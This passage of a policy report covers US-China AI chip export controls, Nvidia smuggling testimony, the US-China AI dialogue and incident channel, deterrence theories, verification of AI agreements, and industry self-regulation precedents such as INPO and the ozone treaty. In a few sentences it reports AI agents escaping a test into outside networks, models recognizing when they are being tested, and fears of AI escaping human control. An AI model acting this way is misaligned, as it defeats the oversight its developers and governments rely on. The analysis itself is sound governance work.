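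The argument also suits Nvidia's business. China supplied 13 percent of the company's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and Huang has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. In the quarter to January, China accounted for less than 4 percent of the $68.1 billion in revenue that Nvidia (2026) reported, so the company has been lobbying mainly for future sales there.

American model developers have the opposite interest. In January 2026 Amodei likened selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He sincerely fears an authoritarian state with powerful AI, but Anthropic would also benefit if the Chinese companies that undercut its prices had fewer chips. Chip buyers also gain when there is less competition for supply. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of chips, backed a bill in 2025 that would have put American customers ahead of Chinese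 ones. But the developers aren't unanimous. Altman said in 2025 that his instinct was that export controls don't work.

China has a similar conflict. Its internet companies want Nvidia's chips, while the government wants them to buy Chinese ones. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several major companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. xAI, by contrast, had 100,000 comparable chips in one data center in 2024. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. The company gave no reason, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace."

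### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

For years, Nvidia and its CEO, Jensen Huang, denied that anyone was diverting the company's best chips to China. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling.

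Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that US officials are investigating for smuggling. Its former executive Alice Huang had a relationship with Jensen Huang, and US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. He testified that he hadn't believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed's history shows how a buyer can satisfy a rule on paper. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, according to McGuire, who draws on reporting by *The New York Times*, an entity owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singaporean entity. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash,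 yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

Huang learned of the government's investigation in 2024. Megaspeed later resisted Nvidia's attempts to examine some of the chips in its data centers, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. McGuire writes that Megaspeed still kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. One possible source was the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. The affiliate could still buy chips because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese companies inside the United States.

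Huang's written statement says that Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. The strength of this defense depends on how hard Nvidia tried to find out. US export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but investigators have to prove it, and the seller profits from every sale it doesn't question. The maximum civil fine is usually twice the value of the sale. A seller with a 75 percent gross margin, roughly Nvidia's, makes $75 on a $100 sale and risks a $200 fine. On those figures alone, it would profit on average from an illegal sale if the chance of paying the full fine was below about 38 percent. Nvidia would also risk its right to export, which is worth far more, but a shell company has little to lose.

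Huang argued that no company can stop smuggling alone, and described new compliance staff and software that helps locate chips. The senators were skeptical of him and of the administration. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government let Nvidia put profits before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Trump had publicly supported Huang, who resigned in November and returned within two weeks. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Trump called Huang twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Such close ties may make it hard for the government to punish a company it regulates.

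Nobody has published a reliable count of smuggled chips, and McGuire considers how many there are the most important question the hearings left open. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

### Have the controls held China back?

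Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20 percent. Companies have a reason to complain about the controls if they want them lifted, but also a reason to avoid admitting weakness to investors and customers.

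China's own chips don't yet fill the gap. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025 McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and supports the controls, projected that all of Huawei's AI chips would supply about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. He projected that this would fall to about 2 percent in 2027 because Nvidia's output was growing faster.

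Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, in line with the 2026 estimates of four to eight months. At the same rate of algorithmic progress as before, a lag of that length corresponds to between a third and a half of the leader's computing power, not 4 percent. Stockpiled, licensed, rented and smuggled chips make up some of the difference. Chinese developers can also learn from American research and train their models on the answers of American ones.

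The lag may have stayed steady because controls stopped China from catching up, or because other factors kept the gap constant and the controls mattered little. Reuters takes the first view in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), but notes that Chinese companies are finding workarounds. DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than many people thought in January 2025, because DeepSeek trained it with chips that Nvidia had designed to fall outside the 2022 rule.

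### China's own controls

China's strongest reply has been to restrict exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many other machines. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began to require export licenses for seven of these metals. The following month, a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week.

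That October, Beijing announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the goods' value. The rule copied the American claim to control foreign-made chips. After Trump and Xi met on October 30, China suspended its new rule for a year, and the United States suspended one that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. So China can retaliate strongly enough to get Washington to suspend some of its export controls.

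On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on AI itself. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, along with 17 in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of models trained on the most sensitive national data, of powerful agents built for defense or critical infrastructure, and of AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Other technologies would need a license. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (October 2026), these include any model that meets one of three conditions:

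- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls wouldn't apply to technology that's already public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, but its weights are already available, so the controls would hardly affect it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is as large, but its weights are closed, so Baidu would need a license to install it on a foreign customer's computers.

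Access to future open-weight models is less certain. The draft rule offers a simplified license for open-source exports, but officials can still refuse to grant it. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models. If Beijing used the rule to limit access, American developers would face less competition on price, and users everywhere would lose some protection against a dominant supplier.

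The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, and the ban on malware tools supports this. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the ministry's assurance that the controls don't target any country. But 南风窗 also points to an economic purpose by connecting the draft to Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents. Manus moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026. Public comment on the draft closed on November 15, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules arrive.

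The ministry responded to the latest American rule with another threat the day after it appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) points out that Washington had announced the rule as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi.

### What a lead is for

Supporters of the controls say that a lead gives the front-runner time to be careful and, by Amodei's reasoning, every extra month can be used for safety work. Opponents reply that controls convince China that the United States wants to keep it permanently inferior, so China hurries to build its own chips and the United States loses its influence over China's AI industry. In the 2013 race model, safety rises with the lead and falls with enmity, so controls that increased both in the same proportion would leave safety unchanged.

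One kind of evidence that could help settle this is whether China's lag grows when controls tighten. The rule on rented chips offers a test, since existing providers need licenses by February 2027. If the lag hasn't widened a year or so later, either Chinese firms are getting around the controls or computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe.

Opponents of the controls predict that sales will keep China dependent on American chips, but Beijing held back imports of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them. China was also trying to make its own chips before the controls, and set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. The controls may have made that effort more urgent, but selling chips now doesn't seem to reverse it. This counts against Nvidia's argument more than against the worry about hostility.

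The third is whether China refuses safety cooperation and gives chips as the reason. The two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, while controls were in force, so controls don't rule out modest agreements. They could be a bigger obstacle to more demanding ones, because China might ask for chips in exchange for accepting limits on its AI.

The supporters' case also requires someone to use the lead over China to be more cautious, and American companies have used only a little of it that way. The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 ranged from two weeks to four months. They had other causes, and neither company said it was using the lead.

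No single American company controls the country's lead over China. OpenAI may be six months ahead of the best Chinese developer, but Anthropic and Google are much closer behind. If OpenAI alone stopped for six months, they would overtake it long before a Chinese company caught up. The country can use its lead for safety only if its companies slow down together, and antitrust law makes that risky without new legislation. Until they do, export controls mostly give American companies more time to race each other.

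## The US-China dialogue on AI

Export controls may lengthen the American lead over China, but they can't make China more careful. That would take an agreement, which is the third step in Amodei's September proposal. American and Chinese officials have talked about AI since 2024. So far they have agreed to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, continue the talks, and set up a way to warn each other about accidents.

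### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

That November, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so the promise required little of them, and it included no way to verify compliance. It still gave later negotiators a principle that both leaders had accepted.

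Under Trump, AI became a subject for trade negotiators. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries discussed AI in September 2026 during their eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

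Including AI in trade talks lets negotiators exchange a concession on safety for one on tariffs or chips, but a dispute over tariffs could then interrupt the safety talks. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

### Two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi approved an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents at their September summit, and each government published its own account. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

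| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Terminology** | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

Both texts leave out details that matter more than the disagreement over the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites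 Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

If an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and entered a Chinese power company's network, it would look like American hacking to Beijing. A quick warning could prevent retaliation, but Washington can send one only if the company knows what its agents have done and reports it. Even Australia, an American ally, waited months to hear about OpenAI's Medicare breach. Beijing would also need a reason to believe the warning, since a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. Records of the agents' actions would make the explanation more credible, but they could also reveal how the company's models work.

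### The exchange due in November

Both sides described what they wanted to discuss next. In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the agreement listed neither subject.

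Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests three subjects for the November talks: a common definition of a "major risk," reporting rules with deadlines and consequences for a country that breaks them, and a say for more countries. It cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said there had been too little time in September to settle specifics. The proposed reporting rules are more demanding than anything in the September texts, though a commentary doesn't commit Beijing to them.

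When a reporter asked on October 8 when the dialogue would meet, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson referred him to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). By November 17 the governments still hadn't announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific Rim countries. Yonhap had understood the promised exchange to mean this meeting. If so, the exchange took place but produced few publicly known results. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific safety mechanism.

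BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a better result. But BigGo is a news aggregator, its article doesn't explain what the guardrails are, and the Chinese account doesn't support the claim. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, or any result from one, by early December.

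Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

### Willingness and refusal

Trump has accepted contact with China on AI but not common rules. At the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down joint safety work, around the time he announced the voluntary accord with American companies. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." In Shenzhen, Trump again promised to oppose "globalist" regulation (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). According to the Chinese account,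 he also called for the two countries to cooperate on super intelligence.

Xi sounds much more willing. At the White House, he called for AI to remain "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports, and he repeated the call in Shenzhen. In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

These statements are weak evidence of how much either leader fears a disaster. Rules that hold back the country that is ahead in AI hurt that country and help the one behind, so Xi and Trump would probably talk much as they do even if neither thought AI was dangerous.

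*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is informative because the journal's main readers are party officials, whom Beijing has no need to impress with its concern for safety. But the essay doesn't set policy, and officials who read that AI could become so powerful may decide that China needs to build it first.

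China also declined to endorse a nonbinding declaration on military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed in Seoul in September 2024. It has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies or data centers, and the United States has not made China that offer either.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the calmer relationship more durable. This is probably the strongest argument for the dialogue, since the officials who would have to handle a crisis may at least already know one another.

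### Are both states racing for the same thing?

American officials often describe AI development as a single race. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI first.

Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. It seems to treat AI more as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, than as a decisive weapon. In August 2025, China's State Council set targets for the adoption of AI devices and agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Xi told the Politburo that year that AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications.

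Beijing's chip policy also suggests that it doesn't expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years. If it did, it would want every chip it could get, but it held back imports of the H200, evidently because it cared more about building up China's own chip industry. Washington had approved those sales, so it wasn't acting as if a few months' lead in AI would be decisive either.

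But China's 2017 national plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working toward superintelligence. The Chinese government can direct these companies more easily than the US government can direct American ones. A secret state project is also possible, though it would have to compete with the companies for scarce chips and engineers.

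In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Such talk makes caution look like weakness, makes cooperation with the other side harder to defend at home, and can start a real race. If American officials say China is racing and cut off its chip supply to win, Chinese leaders have a reason to fund their own chips and models. American officials can then cite that spending as proof that they were right.

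In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the evidence didn't show China in an all-out race for superintelligence, and that the idea that it was served people who wanted lighter regulation at home. AI companies do gain when legislators believe that any new rule will help China.

The argument is plausible but hard to test. China wanted its own chip industry well before the export controls, so American hostility didn't create that ambition. By 2026 the companies were also racing one another, whatever their governments wanted. The argument is stronger for a step neither government has taken yet, which is taking over AI development to beat the other.

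If China does mainly want widespread use of AI, a limit on self-improvement would set it back less than it would set back the United States, where the companies closest to self-improvement are. Beijing could then accept such a limit fairly easily, while Washington would be harder to persuade.

### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will restrain each other through threats. If a state saw that a rival was close to dominance through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. It could begin with spying, escalate to hidden hacking that spoils training runs, then attack power plants or data centers openly, and finally use missiles. Since each side expects this, neither makes an all-out attempt at dominance. Hendrycks and his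 coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The theory depends on states having accurate intelligence about each other's AI projects. Suppose a state would lose 100 units if its rival achieved dominance, and expects to lose 20 units to retaliation if it sabotages the rival's project. If sabotage were certain to work, the state would do better by attacking whenever it put the rival's chance of success above 20 percent. But if its intelligence is often wrong, it may attack a harmless project because it estimates the chance at 25 percent, and ignore a secret one that it puts at 10 percent when the true chance is 60. Hendrycks and his coauthors recognize this problem and recommend that states be open about their data centers and make clear which projects would provoke an attack.

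Nuclear deterrence depends less on such estimates, because a government will usually know that a nuclear strike has happened before it retaliates. To carry out a threat to sabotage an AI project, it has to act earlier, on a forecast. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubted that threats against AI projects would stabilize the competition as nuclear deterrence had.

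Events in 2026 don't fit the theory well. If Beijing were watching for an attempt at dominance, Anthropic's November 10 filing about the accelerating pace of AI progress would have been a fairly clear sign of one. Nine days later, Xi and Trump held hands and hugged briefly during talks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China may have made threats in private, or its leaders may not have believed the claim. But deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat, and no American company has cited a Chinese threat as a reason to slow down.

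The theory may better describe a later period, once governments are convinced that the prize is real. Both sides would then have a reason to hide or scatter their data centers, which would make any agreement harder to verify.

### A sprint that defeats its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take aim at proposals for a government-led sprint in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The usual case for a sprint is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They accept this for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions from it:

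- A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished.
- An AI that can defeat a great power could also defeat the people who built it, and a sprint leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
- Whoever controls such a system at home could ignore courts, voters and legislatures, so a democracy might win the race and stop being one.

Racing for a prize becomes more dangerous as the prize becomes more valuable. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma," which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

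This argument is strong against anyone who accepts all its premises, but a government can accept the premise about military advantage and reject the one about danger. An official who thinks alignment is an ordinary engineering problem will see a large advantage and a manageable risk. A government that holds this view is in a prisoner's dilemma instead. Disagreement about the difficulty of alignment therefore matters as much between states as it does between Amodei and Lifland.

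Katzke and Futerman's argument also concerns starting a Manhattan Project for AI, which neither government has publicly decided to do. American companies began racing for customers and capital without an order from Washington, so their race could continue even if the argument persuaded a president not to start such a project.

### Arms control as a bargain

Theories of arms control start from the idea that rivals sign a limit when both gain from it and can verify it without revealing too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains that states seldom reach such agreements because the information that shows a state is complying can also help its rival attack it. With AI, an inspector who can confirm what a data center is training also learns where to attack it, and perhaps how the model works.

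Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. Both are true of AI. For example, the same chips can train a model for designing weapons and run a shopping assistant.

This theory predicts that the two governments will first agree on measures that require little sacrifice or no inspection. The record since 2024 fits that prediction better than it fits a sabotage standoff or an all-out race. The nuclear statement required little sacrifice, the incident channel has no inspectors, and neither side has given up any capability it wanted.

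A more demanding agreement would require the US to offer China something in return. China wants chips, but supplying them in exchange for limits on AI could undermine those limits, because chips make more powerful AI possible. The US could instead sell chips that report their location or use, which would help with inspection. Beijing is suspicious of such chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that H20 chips could be tracked or switched off remotely.

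The two sides also describe their relationship differently. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in September that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage," according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He was speaking generally, but Amodei's plan to seek an agreement from a position of strength is hard to reconcile with this.

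### What each level of agreement would have to verify

Amodei describes possible agreements with China ranging from a ban on narrow dangerous uses to a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement. The table adds three measures between these two, roughly in order of how much an inspector would have to see.

| Agreement | What needs checking | Methods | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | Models refuse help with biological weapons; no AI can launch nuclear weapons | Test released models | Nobody will open military command systems to a rival |
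| Incident warnings | Each side reports promptly and fully | Compare reports with victims' records | An unreported incident looks like no incident |
| Common tests before release | Developers tested the real model, honestly | Joint or repeated tests | Models can recognize tests, and some are never released |
| Cap on training runs | How many chips each side has, and what they are doing | Chip accounting, power monitoring, inspections | Unregistered chips and better algorithms |
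| Speed limit on self-improvement | When training ended, and what the new model did next | Inspections of computer records | AI research looks like other computer use |

A narrow ban can work with little verification if each side has its own reasons to comply. A government that lets software launch its nuclear missiles endangers itself, so the promise not to do so will probably hold without inspectors. A ban on AI help with biological weapons is less likely to hold, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model after it has passed its tests.

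Limits on training are harder to cheat on because they concern physical objects. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional snapshots of the models they train and that inspectors examine a random sample of chips. The sample can be small. If a forbidden training run uses 1 percent of a country's registered chips, inspectors who pick 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip used in the run.

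This method does not cover unregistered chips. An H200 running at 40 percent of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take about 32,000 H200s for 90 days. The middle estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone was 140,000. Many of those were weaker than the H200, and they are scattered among many owners, but an inspector couldn't rule out a hidden cluster large enough for such a run. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would have to count those at the factory.

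Algorithmic progress makes chip accounting less effective every year. If algorithms become six times more efficient annually, a model of the same ability would need only about 5,400 chips after one year and 900 after two. Chip accounting could therefore support a pause of a year or two much better than a permanent limit, unless the agreement also restricted research on algorithms.

Power monitoring needs no permission, because satellites can detect cooling equipment and power lines. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists energy monitoring among its methods. With servers and cooling included, an H200 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so the 32,000-chip cluster would need roughly 45 megawatts. A site that size is easy to see, but from above it looks like many ordinary data centers. Power use can reveal an enormous project, but today's frontier models don't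 require one, and a developer could also split the work among several sites.

Software can confirm a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. This method could detect a chip registered in Singapore but running in Beijing, though not a chip that its owner has disconnected.

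An inspector inside the data center can learn much more, especially with access to its records. A speed limit on self-improvement would also require inspection. If both countries agreed to the 90-day wait that Amodei wants in American law, inspectors would have to know when each new model finished training, find every copy, and check that none was helping to build its successor. A model could switch from writing software for customers to writing training software for its developer while using the same chips and the same amount of power.

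American companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, but those evaluators are American or British, and the companies can still keep secrets out of the evaluators' reports. Beijing would have little reason to trust these evaluators, and Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials read Anthropic's research records. Inspectors from a neutral country might be acceptable to both, or the two sides could jointly build a device that examined the records and reported only whether a lab had broken the rule. Each side would then have to make sure the other hadn't tampered with the device. The engineers who could build it mostly work for the companies it would inspect or for the two governments.

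## Nuclear power, ozone and chemicals: earlier cases of rivals coordinating

Companies in other dangerous industries have tried to restrain themselves together, with mixed results. American nuclear operators created a strict inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Makers of ozone-destroying chemicals came to support a 1987 treaty that has ended nearly all production of those chemicals. American chemical companies adopted a safety program called Responsible Care in 1989, but its members cut pollution no faster than other companies.

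### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That December, the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. In Rees's history of this change, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), officials say the utilities had behaved like islands before the accident. Afterwards the utilities understood that one careless operator could turn the public and the government against them all.

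The utilities also share the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage exceeds a plant's own insurance, every reactor owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor at the 2023 rate. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for a mistake at someone else's plant. Reddy, who discusses the act as a model for AI insurance, points out that this gives each operator a stake in the others' safety. The act also caps the industry's total liability, so the public would still bear much of the cost of the worst accidents.

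*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked in 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third of them were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant, watching its operators handle simulated emergencies and studying how people did their jobs. The inspectors did not work through a checklist. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

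Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant would be shut down. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive told Claims Journal (2010). The public never saw the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer did, and it charged well-run plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere or risk losing its coverage.

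The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure without a regulator. INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. A chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group, records that INPO's president wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, in January 1986 that standards were "unacceptably low." Little changed, and in March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on the job. INPO condemned the company's recovery plan in January 1988. The company's president resigned within weeks, and its chairman retired that April. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost the company roughly $300 million by its own estimate.

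INPO had found the problem at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, and its concerns helped bring the shutdown about. But the company replaced its leaders only when the closed plant was losing money every month. This is evidence against the blogger Devanney's argument that INPO would keep plants safe without the federal regulator, at least for a company whose managers are willing to ignore their peers.

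Safety improved a great deal over the period. INPO's president told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010, while workers' collective exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO. Operators had a financial motive too. An INPO executive quoted in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million.

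These utilities also hardly competed with one another. In 1979 most were local monopolies whose prices the state controlled, so a utility in Georgia could lend its best engineers to one in Illinois without losing customers. INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, but operators still lost little by sharing what they knew, because customers can't tell one plant's electricity from another's.

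New reactor companies are racing one another, and INPO has had trouble recruiting them. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal program for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's program for suppliers. The government wanted reactors in the program to sustain a nuclear reaction by July 4. An adviser to one of the companies, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Some of the others may join once they have plants to run, and insurers may require it. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections on the grounds that the industry's own safety culture was strong, although only the existing operators had earned that confidence.

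### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for more than a decade. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

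Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become a poor business because American consumers and regulators had turned against CFC spray cans in the 1970s, leaving producers with too many factories. DuPont had identified substitutes by the end of that decade, but it stopped funding the research because it expected them to cost 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. A ban would create a market for the substitutes, and only a few large companies had the skill to supply it.

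Customers could afford the switch from CFCs. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would add $18, or 3 percent, to its cost.

DuPont also had a reason to want limits that covered its foreign rivals. US producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban on CFC spray cans, while European producers kept selling. After British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, DuPont expected strict new American rules, and a treaty would at least put the same burden on the Europeans.

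Scientific evidence did influence DuPont, whose managers said they had simply followed the science. The company's own scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer, and the 1988 announcement came within days of a major scientific report. But DuPont had resisted restrictions for years on the grounds that the science was uncertain, and it stopped when it had a more profitable product to sell. Other companies in its lobbying alliance felt betrayed, according to Smith (1998). DuPont earned less from the ban than it had hoped, because Congress taxed some of the extra profit and electronics makers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's substitute.

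Even with a willing producer, countries had a reason to hold out, because each would benefit from an intact ozone layer whether or not it gave up CFCs itself. Members of the Montreal Protocol therefore agreed not to trade CFCs, or products that contained them, with countries that stayed out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers this threat the main incentive to join and notes that members never had to carry it out.

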